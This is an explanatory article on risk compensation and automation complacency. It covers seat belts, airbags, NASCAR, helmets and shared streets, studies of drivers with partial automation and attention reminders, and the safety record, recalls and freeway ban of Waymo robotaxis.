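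Their data can't really show that. The sample had only 16 accidents with a clearly visible injury or worse. Airbags seemed to reduce the chance of such an accident by about 20%, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. The size of the offset also depends on the predicted benefit of airbags. The paper compares its result with a predicted reduction of up to 40%, which would mean an offset of 50%, but elsewhere it gives the official prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Against the 20% figure, there is no offset. The study also didn't measure driving speed.

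Airbags show how much the choice of car can matter. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) reports that in fatal crashes between a car with an airbag and one without, the driver with the airbag was at fault almost three-quarters of the time. The people in the other car usually suffered most of the harm. Airbags may have led drivers to take more risks, or drivers who expected to crash may have been more likely to buy airbags. Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers in Washington were more likely to buy them. If that was also true elsewhere, it would make airbags look more protective than they are.

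### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids many of the differences that complicate research on ordinary roads. In the American NASCAR series, similar cars race on the same tracks, mostly in dry weather, and everyone must use the required safety equipment. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR races to measure how drivers responded as their cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they analysed races from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. By the earlier formula, harm is then multiplied by 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918, so it falls by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset of 18%. Sobel told Insurance Journal for *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that total injuries therefore still go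 down.

Sobel and Nesbit also followed five drivers through much of their careers and found that they had more accidents as their cars got safer. This rules out the explanation that safer cars attracted more reckless drivers, but the five also got older. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found a stronger response, with up to 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% improvement in safety. A 3.8% increase would offset about 34% of the improvement.

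In *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010), Pope and Tollison studied a rule that made race drivers wear a head and neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. Drivers kept most of the benefit, but the additional accidents put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint didn't protect, in more danger.

NASCAR also introduced softer track walls and safer seats around the same time, so the changes are hard to attribute to the restraint alone. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reports that about 3,000 crashes in five years caused no deaths in competition. At the average rate on American highways, 3,000 crashes would kill about 15 people. Race and highway crashes are too different for an exact comparison, but extra crashes clearly didn't cancel out the protection for drivers.

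Formula One is a more extreme case. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior*, safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties the same on average, an offset of about 100%. Drivers responded more strongly when the changes made a crash less likely to kill them. Elvik, by contrast, had expected people to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries. The difference may be because racing drivers know their equipment well and think about crashing much more often than commuters do.

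### Helmets, masks and health

Bicycle helmets could change how both cyclists and the drivers around them behave. The psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle in England and measured how closely some 2,500 vehicles passed him. The average distance was 1.2 to 1.3 metres, and vehicles came about 8.5 cm closer when he wore a helmet. The statistician Jake Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that this difference didn't matter for safety because the passing distances were more than a metre, but Walker disagreed. Passing distance is only an indirect measure of danger, and all the data came from one rider.

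Cyclists themselves don't seem to take many more risks when they wear a helmet. In one experiment, people who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, but people who usually didn't wear one rode equally fast either way. A helmet law mostly affects the second group, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a law to make people ride faster. Olivier and his colleagues also reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen didn't support the idea that wearing a helmet leads people to take more risks, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

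Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau reviewed the health evidence in 2020, when some officials worried that face masks would make people careless about other precautions against COVID-19. In mask trials from before the pandemic, people who wore masks didn't wash their hands less, and in two trials they reported washing them more. The trials didn't test whether people kept their distance.

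Research on HIV prevention is less consistent. Circumcision lowers men's risk of getting HIV, and across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcised men weren't more likely to skip condoms or have several partners. Researchers disagree more about how condoms affect behavior. Some think people who carry them have more risky sex, both with and without them, and that this helps explain why handing out condoms hasn't always reduced HIV. But people who expect to have risky sex are also more likely to get condoms.

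### Streets that feel less safe

If people take more risk when they feel protected, a street that feels less safe might make them more careful. Shared space is a street design based on this idea. It removes kerbs, road markings and signs so that drivers are less sure who has priority and have to slow down and watch other people.

The Dutch engineer Hans Monderman made the approach famous with his work in the town of Drachten. After the town removed the traffic lights from one busy junction, crashes fell from about nine a year to about one. But the town also turned the junction into a roundabout, which usually reduces crashes by itself. Towns also tend to rebuild junctions after several bad years, when crashes would probably have fallen anyway.

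Sweden accidentally tested the same idea nationwide in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to the right. According to Building Speed, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal. Deaths took about two years to return to their earlier level. Unfamiliar roads probably made drivers more careful, although Sweden also ran a huge publicity campaign and temporarily lowered speed limits. If fear was the cause, its effect wore off as people got used to driving on the right. A shared street might likewise lose some of its effect on people who use it every day.

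The uncertainty is also much harder on blind pedestrians than on sighted ones. They use kerbs to find the edge of the road, their guide dogs learn to stop at kerbs, and they can't make eye contact with drivers to agree on who goes first. In a 2015 British survey by the blind politician Chris Holmes, 63% of respondents rated their experience of shared space as poor and 35% said they avoided it. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the reported avoidance also points to a problem with the crash results, because a street can have fewer injuries without being safer for blind and older people if they stay away from it.

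Simon Moody and Steve Melia filmed a shared street in Ashford, England, and found that most pedestrians detoured from the path they would have preferred and often gave way to cars. Pedestrians also said they had felt safer with the old layout. So the design seems to have made pedestrians more careful as well as drivers, even though it was meant to give pedestrians more freedom. In 2018, the British government asked local authorities to pause new schemes that put cars and pedestrians on one level surface.

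### An argument against safety laws

Critics of the theory of risk compensation say that people have used it to oppose measures that save lives. Opponents of safety equipment on trains made a similar argument in the nineteenth century, before the theory existed. In the early 1980s, John Adams argued that a British seat-belt law might not save lives and could shift injuries from drivers to pedestrians. Parliament insisted on a scientific evaluation alongside the law, and two years later the evaluators concluded that Adams's fears hadn't come true. Adams replied that breath tests for drunk drivers had started at the same time and could explain the fall in deaths.

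After Congress stopped penalizing states without motorcycle helmet laws in 1976, many states repealed or weakened theirs. Opponents mostly appealed to personal freedom, but some also argued that helmets make riders reckless. Pooled research on crashes suggests that a helmet reduces a motorcyclist's risk of dying in a crash by about 42%. To lose that whole benefit, riders would need to have about 72% more crashes of the same severity (0.42 / 0.58). If they responded as strongly as the drivers in Sobel and Nesbit's research, they would take only about 8% more risk. Robertson, too, concluded that helmet laws had reduced motorcyclists' deaths.

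Delay also does harm. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars in the United States during the period Cohen and Einav studied. If no state had a strictly enforced belt law, and such laws would cut those deaths by 5% to 9%, each year of delay would mean 1,750 to 3,150 more deaths. A legislator who rejected such a law because of Peltzman's study would have given far too much weight to a weak estimate. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau likewise argued that, in health policy, belief in risk compensation was a greater threat than risk compensation itself.

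Research has refuted the claim that people always give back all the protection, but not the claim that they sometimes give back part of it. The two critics whom Winston and colleagues cite therefore went too far in saying that research had repeatedly refuted the theory. NHTSA's estimate of the lives that safety technology saved from 1960 to 2012 doesn't settle whether people give back part of the protection, because its model starts with the crashes that actually happened. If safer cars caused some of those crashes, the model would still count the survivors as people whom the technology had saved.

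### Who gives back the most

The offsets below come from very different kinds of research, and several are rough calculations from published results.

| Measure | Estimated offset | Who bore the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| American car standards, 1960s | About 100% (Peltzman), but much less in later work | Pedestrians and motorcyclists, according to Peltzman |
| ABS in Munich taxis | About 100% of the expected fall in crashes, but less of the fall in harm | Not clear |
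| Strict seat-belt laws | At most about 20% to 55%, and possibly none | No consistent rise in deaths outside cars |
| Airbags in Washington State | 0% or 50%, depending on the prediction, with a very wide margin of error | Not measured |
| Safer NASCAR cars | About 18% to 34% | Other drivers, spectators and pit crews |
| Safer Formula One cars, 1963–73 | About 100% | The drivers |
| Bicycle helmets | Little or none from cyclists' own behaviour | Cyclists, if drivers pass too closely |
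| Face masks | None found for hand washing | Nobody, as far as the trials could show |

Apart from Peltzman's disputed result, the largest offsets come from people who drive for a living. They fit the theory's conditions well because they notice the protection and gain from taking more risk. Taxi drivers, for example, may earn more by finishing each trip sooner.

Noticing a protection doesn't seem to be enough to make people take more risks. People notice a seat belt or helmet each time they put it on, yet most change their behaviour little, probably because they have little to gain from doing so. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, seems to have reduced most kinds of crashes more reliably than anti-lock brakes. It rarely does anything a driver would notice in normal driving, so drivers have less to compensate for.

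## Why people stop checking automation, in the laboratory and at the wheel

Unlike electronic stability control, many automated systems rely on a person to watch for mistakes, and that person may gradually stop watching. Psychologists call this automation complacency. A driver whose car has steered itself well for weeks may be reading a message when the car fails to react to a stopped truck.

### Where the attention goes

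People can attend closely to only a few things at once, so they tend to look where they often find something new or useful. Suppose a car's steering system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. A driver who travels at 60 mph and looks at the road every two seconds will look about 30,000 times for each mistake. All but one of those looks change nothing, whereas almost every look at a phone brings something new. The driver's attention can therefore drift to the phone even if the driver never decides that the road no longer matters.

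Complacency differs from risk compensation, which is a choice. A driver who sets the cruise control 10 mph higher because the car steers so well is compensating, even if he watches the road the whole time. Complacency also differs from automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. A driver shows automation bias when he turns into a closed road because the navigation screen shows a turn there.

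Complacency and compensation can be hard to tell apart at the wheel. One driver may text because the car has never missed a stopped vehicle, and so misjudge the risk, while another knows that the car sometimes misses them and accepts the risk. Better information might change the first driver's behaviour, but probably not the second's.

It is sometimes reasonable to watch a machine less. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums, and there is little reason to. Even a person who checks a machine as often as its reliability warrants will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show that people watch too little, researchers need to compare how many failures they catch under different conditions, such as when the machine behaves differently or when they have no other task.

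The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever can't be automated. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But earlier research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People also lose skill at tasks they no longer do by hand, so they are out of practice when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

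### A flight simulator with an unreliable assistant

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

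Each participant used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one gauge drifted from its normal position. The program usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the program wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

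For half the participants, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for some and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the program left both halves the same number of faults to catch themselves.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable program were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant program were catching far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off. People who had used the constant program then improved but never caught up with the other group. Both groups had been similarly good at spotting faults by hand during practice, so the difference seems to come from what they learned to expect of the program.

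Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in detection between the more and less reliable constant programs. To catch every fault the program missed, a person had to look at the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes. They would find nothing to do on 58 of those looks with the more reliable program, compared with 53 with the less reliable one. If people simply watched less when looking was less often useful, detection should have been somewhat worse with the more reliable program. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

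They explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People often form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and routine and repetition strengthen that view. A program that always behaves the same way gives them no reason to reconsider, even if it misses almost half the faults, while one that gets noticeably worse every 20 minutes keeps them from settling on a fixed view.

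In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This is good evidence that the earlier participants could have seen the faults but were too busy with other tasks to look. Other tasks aren't the only cause of lapses, though. People who supervised a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes got worse at spotting hazards as the drive went on, even though watching was their main job.

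Moving attention elsewhere also has benefits. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people monitored the gauges better when the computer took over the joystick task, at least until they had practised for a while. But they noticed only about half of the small irregularities in the computer's tracking, and only a quarter of those in its fuel management. They did no worse when they took a task back after ten minutes, but that is far too short to test Bainbridge's worry that people lose skills when they go for months without doing a job by hand.

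### Practice, instructions and the sense of control

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays a central role in both problems. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it. They also found that training, instructions and working in a team didn't prevent automation bias. Telling drivers in the owner's manual to watch the road is therefore unlikely to be enough.

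It is less clear that automation makes people take more risks. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 149 students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a little money, but students lost the money for a balloon if it burst. In the first experiment, students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pressed a key for each pump, and after 14.8 when the computer pumped and they only chose when to stop, excluding balloons that burst. In the second, students felt less in control and took slightly less risk when the computer decided more about how the pumping started.

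In the third experiment, a warning sometimes flashed when the balloon was about half full. Students stopped after an average of 37.4 pumps when the warning appeared on 80% of balloons, and after 32.5 when it appeared on 20%. Chen and Zhang count the extra pumps as more risk-taking and suggest that a reliable warning makes people feel more in control.

But the extra pumps may have been sensible. If the warning flashes at the 30th pump, the balloon will burst somewhere between the 55th and 66th, so a student who has learned how the warning works can safely continue for a while. The number of burst balloons didn't change significantly, so the students seem to have used the better information to earn more. None of the three experiments asked anyone to catch a machine's mistakes, so they provide little evidence about complacency. But they are some evidence against the idea that handing control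 to a machine generally makes people reckless.

### How a better system can lead to more missed failures

If people watch less as a machine improves, the improvement can backfire. The number of failures that nobody catches is

missed failures = failures × share that the person misses

The figures below are invented and describe three versions of a driving system.

| Version | Failures per million miles | Share that drivers miss | Missed failures per million miles |
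|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Improved | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Nearly perfect | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The improved version fails a tenth as often as the early one, but drivers are 15 times as likely to miss each failure, so the number they miss rises by half. An upgrade leads to more missed failures whenever the share that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks.

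This effect has a limit, because drivers can't miss more failures than occur. In this example, a version with fewer than 20 failures per million miles would have fewer missed failures than the early version even if drivers missed every one. The most dangerous system is therefore one that is reliable enough for people to stop watching it but still fails often enough to require their attention.

The simulator experiment gives reason to doubt that this pattern always holds. Participants were about equally inattentive to a program that caught 56% of the faults and one that caught 88%, so the better program left fewer faults uncaught. Both programs were far less reliable than a modern car on a highway. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance with a program that was at least 99% reliable, but they didn't test one.

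### A month in a car that steers itself

Many new cars offer partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, and so is a monitor of the kind Bainbridge described.

The road safety group IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist and recorded them for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when they drove unassisted. This was true whether they used the system a lot or hardly at all.

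Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) divided the drivers in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Two groups, of ten drivers each, became more distracted when using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. These nine had the newest attention reminders, but the researchers had also picked them because they drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. The researchers suggest that this experience may have made them relax sooner.

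An earlier analysis of ten Volvo drivers found an even larger change. After a month with Pilot Assist, the drivers were over three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to drive with no hands on the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). With so few drivers, one or two unusual people can greatly skew these ratios.

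Drivers who already know the technology don't seem to be more careful. Researchers at Virginia Tech's transportation institute (VTTI) found that experienced users were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the system was active. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four sets of recordings from everyday driving. It found that drivers did other things more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when the car had it but it was off. Drivers new to the technology took longer over dashboard tasks than experienced ones did. Some other on-road research has found little change in distraction apart from more listening to the radio.

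These comparisons can't fully show that automation causes the distraction, because drivers choose when to switch it on. An empty, straight highway is a good place to use automation, but drivers may also be tempted to answer a message there. Some may switch the system on because they want to use their phones. If they would have used their phones anyway, a car that stays in its lane could make them safer. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a study that follows more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each to see whether they turn the system on when they plan to do something else or are getting drowsy. Most earlier research used old versions of the technology and people who were new to it.

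Drivers' choice of road is a weaker explanation for the change over time in the two Volvo groups, unless the drivers also began to use Pilot Assist in easier conditions as the month went on. The attention account fits the change well, since what mainly changed was how much trouble-free driving they had experienced.

How easy that driving is depends on the traffic. The American motoring association AAA (2025) tested five cars with partial automation on congested highways. Something noteworthy went wrong every 3.2 miles on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of these cases, or about once every 3.8 miles. That should be often enough to keep most drivers alert. On a clear highway, the same driver might not have to intervene for hours. A person who learns to trust the system there may still trust it in the next traffic jam.

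### Reminders that drivers learn to satisfy

Car makers know that drivers stop watching, so they build in systems to check that drivers are paying attention. The same IIHS report describes a study of 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot switched on. At that time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then sounded escalating alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

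The drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated beyond the reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. During the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. They had learned how to stop the alarms. The sensor measured force on the wheel, which an inattentive driver can easily apply. A manufacturer that judged attention by escalated warnings would therefore have wrongly concluded that drivers were getting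 much more attentive.

The drivers had little chance to learn why attention mattered. Each covered about 860 miles with Autopilot on. If a system made a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles, about 84% of drivers would see none in that distance. They would see hundreds of reminders, and so get far more practice dismissing reminders than catching mistakes.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety is a property of the whole system of people and machines, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. With the reminders, for example, the sensor correctly registered the nudge and the driver did what the on-screen message asked, but this didn't ensure that anyone was watching the road.

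The reminders may still have been useful, since drivers reliably responded to them and lapses were slightly shorter in the fourth week than in the first. The IIHS researchers say the effect on safety is hard to measure because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but very frequent short lapses can leave little attention in between.

Another approach is to keep drivers involved in the steering. Some systems have shared steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's position in the lane and keeps helping, while others stop steering when the driver turns the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a study in which 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan or Infiniti, General Motors and Tesla cars watched videos of highway driving. In one video, the car came up behind a pickup with a trailer that was weaving in and out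 of its lane. Owners whose cars had shared steering were 48% less likely than the others to say they would pass it hands-free, and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side.

A likely reason is that drivers don't want to keep switching the system back on. Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the difference probably comes more from habit than from knowledge. For each kind of steering, the comparison included one brand that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, which makes it fairer. But people often misjudge what they would do in an emergency, and buyers of different brands may differ in other ways. An experiment that gave the same drivers both kinds of steering would be more convincing.

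Driver-monitoring cameras can miss inattention, although they should be harder to fool than a steering sensor because they record the driver's face. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. Shepardson reported for Reuters that neither driver tried to brake. The NTSB concluded that both had relied too much on the automation, and CNN (2026) reports that the monitoring system missed glances away from the road.

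The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and using a phone. Alcohol impairs both attention and judgment, so this crash is weaker evidence of complacency than a similar one with a sober driver would be. According to the NTSB, another driver had swerved around the same stopped cars moments earlier, then lost control and hit the barriers. An attentive driver might therefore also have crashed, though probably with less harm to the people in the stopped cars.

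The system's design still mattered. The safety issues listed in NTSB (2026) include limitations of driver monitoring, problems in how Ford set up its system and a lack of federal guidelines. Ford let people use BlueCruise at excessive speeds and with automatic emergency braking switched off. The NTSB asked for better detection of distraction, performance standards for partial automation and mandatory recording of crash data, but it can only recommend these changes. Ford pointed to the drunk driver and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

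### Crash records and emergency braking

IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which collects insurance claims, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes (IIHS, 2024). If it did prevent enough of them, that might make up for any harm from distraction. Keeping a steady distance reduces tailgating, and lane centring could stop a car from drifting off the road.

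HLDI compared claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with the warnings and braking had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding lane centring made no significant difference.

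Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then used police records to study the kinds of crashes that partial automation should prevent. At first, the figures seemed to show a benefit for the Rogue.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with cars with no crash avoidance features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% fewer |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% fewer |
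| Partial automation package | 62% fewer |

Going from a 54% reduction in crashes to a 62% reduction eliminates about 17% of the remaining crashes. But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slower roads, where people seldom use partial automation and it does little for them, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights may explain it, since the better-equipped Rogues were more likely to have good ones and the differences were largest in the dark. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

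These results don't show that partial automation is harmless or useless. The records don't include whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and most people use it only occasionally. Suppose drivers switch it on for trips that would otherwise produce 5% of all crashes. Total crashes would fall by only 2.5% if the system halved the crash rate on those trips, and rise by 2.5% if complacency increased it by half. Either change would be easy to miss. The cars were also five to eleven years old at the time of the research, so newer systems may do better.

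Emergency braking has a much clearer record, perhaps partly because of how it divides the work. The driver watches the road as usual, and the car brakes only when a crash seems imminent. As with stability control, drivers don't notice it on an ordinary trip, so it doesn't give them the experience of effortless safety that leads people to look away. If it fails to brake, the driver is at least no less attentive than before. Partial automation reverses the roles, so the car does the routine work and the person waits for a rare failure, a task that people, unlike sensors, get worse at over time.

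This also means that emergency braking can protect drivers who don't already trust it. Partial automation helps only when a driver trusts it enough to switch it on, and the same trust can make the driver worse at monitoring it. But emergency braking can't plan ahead, and there is no sign that the car in either BlueCruise crash braked for the stationary vehicles in its path.

### The combined record of car and driver

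Tesla has made the strongest public claims for a system that still needs a human supervisor, Full Self-Driving. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports the company's claim and the demand for evidence. Even a correct figure would measure the safety of the car with a driver supervising it, not how safe the car would be if the driver stopped watching.

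Suppose a driving system makes one mistake every 50,000 miles that would cause a crash if the driver didn't catch it, and drivers catch 98% of these mistakes. There will be one crash every 2.5 million miles. If drivers read about this record, relax, and catch only 90%, there will be one crash every 500,000 miles, which is five times as many with the same software. A safety record that depends on attentive drivers can therefore mislead later drivers, especially if a company uses it to reassure them.

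Individual crashes are hard to interpret as well. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) said that the car had reportedly been using driver assistance, and that American regulators had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. A month later, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system, so the crash isn't a plain case of a driver trusting the car too much.

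Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings in November, but the government had redacted parts of the records. Without details of what each driver was doing, nobody can separate the car's mistakes from the driver's failure to catch them. The crash data recording that the NTSB recommended could help.

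Transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by features inside the car above mechanical problems as risks to road safety, in a survey covered by Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026). The ranking reflects expert opinion rather than measured harm, but it comes as some governments consider stricter rules and Tesla seeks approval to offer Full Self-Driving across Europe. Regulators need to know how well such a car drives and also how many of its mistakes an ordinary owner still catches after several months of using it.

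## Driverless cars that are safer than they feel

Passengers in a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, don't have to supervise the car, so they have little to be complacent about. They still decide whether to wear a seat belt and, more importantly, whether to get in at all. Fear does harm if it keeps people out of a robotaxi that is safer than the alternative.

### Waymo's record on city streets

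That argument applies only to cars that really are safer, and the best evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. In September 2026, Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury. The 95% figure is slightly better than the 94% that Slotkin quotes.

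Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that operators must send to federal regulators, and checks serious injuries against police reports. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. As Waymo explains on its safety data page, it raises the human injury figures because about a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. If people have 5 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 1 in the suburbs, and Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre, the benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 injury crashes per million miles.

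These adjustments are reasonable, but they make the result depend on choices by the company being assessed. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made different choices in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS that covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each reported crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which removed many trivial bumps. Waymo had 64 crashes left, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

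*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed studies, led by Kusano, in which Waymo's own researchers compared its cars with human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on another comparison, based on insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), that study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, to check whether Waymo's advantage came only from modern equipment.

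| Analysis | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, or 90% against the newest cars |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
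| Waymo, 2026 | 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious ones |

The agreement on injury crashes is impressive because the benchmarks were so different. Waymo's benchmark was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles in its data up to March 2026, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.49. Part of the reduction, though, is because about half the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

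Some details are much less certain than the overall result. The 94% reduction in serious crashes came from about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicted 50, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 83% to 99%. At the human rate in the IIHS data, there would be about five fatal crashes in 220 million miles. Slotkin counts two involving driverless Waymos, neither the Waymo's fault. If Waymos had the human rate, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, so the death count alone can't yet show that they are safer.

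The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nearly everyone believes they drive better than average, and some of them do. Based on the IIHS rates, someone who crashes half as often as average would have 36% fewer crashes at Waymo's rate, while someone who crashes a third as often would gain almost nothing.

### Closed freeways and school buses

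Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars caused the most alarm in 2026. In May, several drove into construction zones, and Waymo recalled its software and suspended freeway driving, then resumed it. In November, three of its cars entered another closed section, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and one appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

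Waymo also issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix for it. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed lanes, but this is weak reassurance. If cars entered closed lanes 20 times without hitting anyone, the chance of hitting a worker could still be as high as 14% each time. A regulator that waited for injuries before acting would leave construction workers exposed to that risk while it gathered data.

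Other failures happened on ordinary streets. In January, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In April, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are also asking why Waymos kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after the company released an update meant to prevent them.

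The injury record is still valid despite these mistakes, because it already includes whatever harm they caused on city streets. But the mistakes do limit how widely the record applies. A low injury rate in central Phoenix is little help in estimating the risk to a road crew on a freeway at night.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) described the outage as a test of the company's service.

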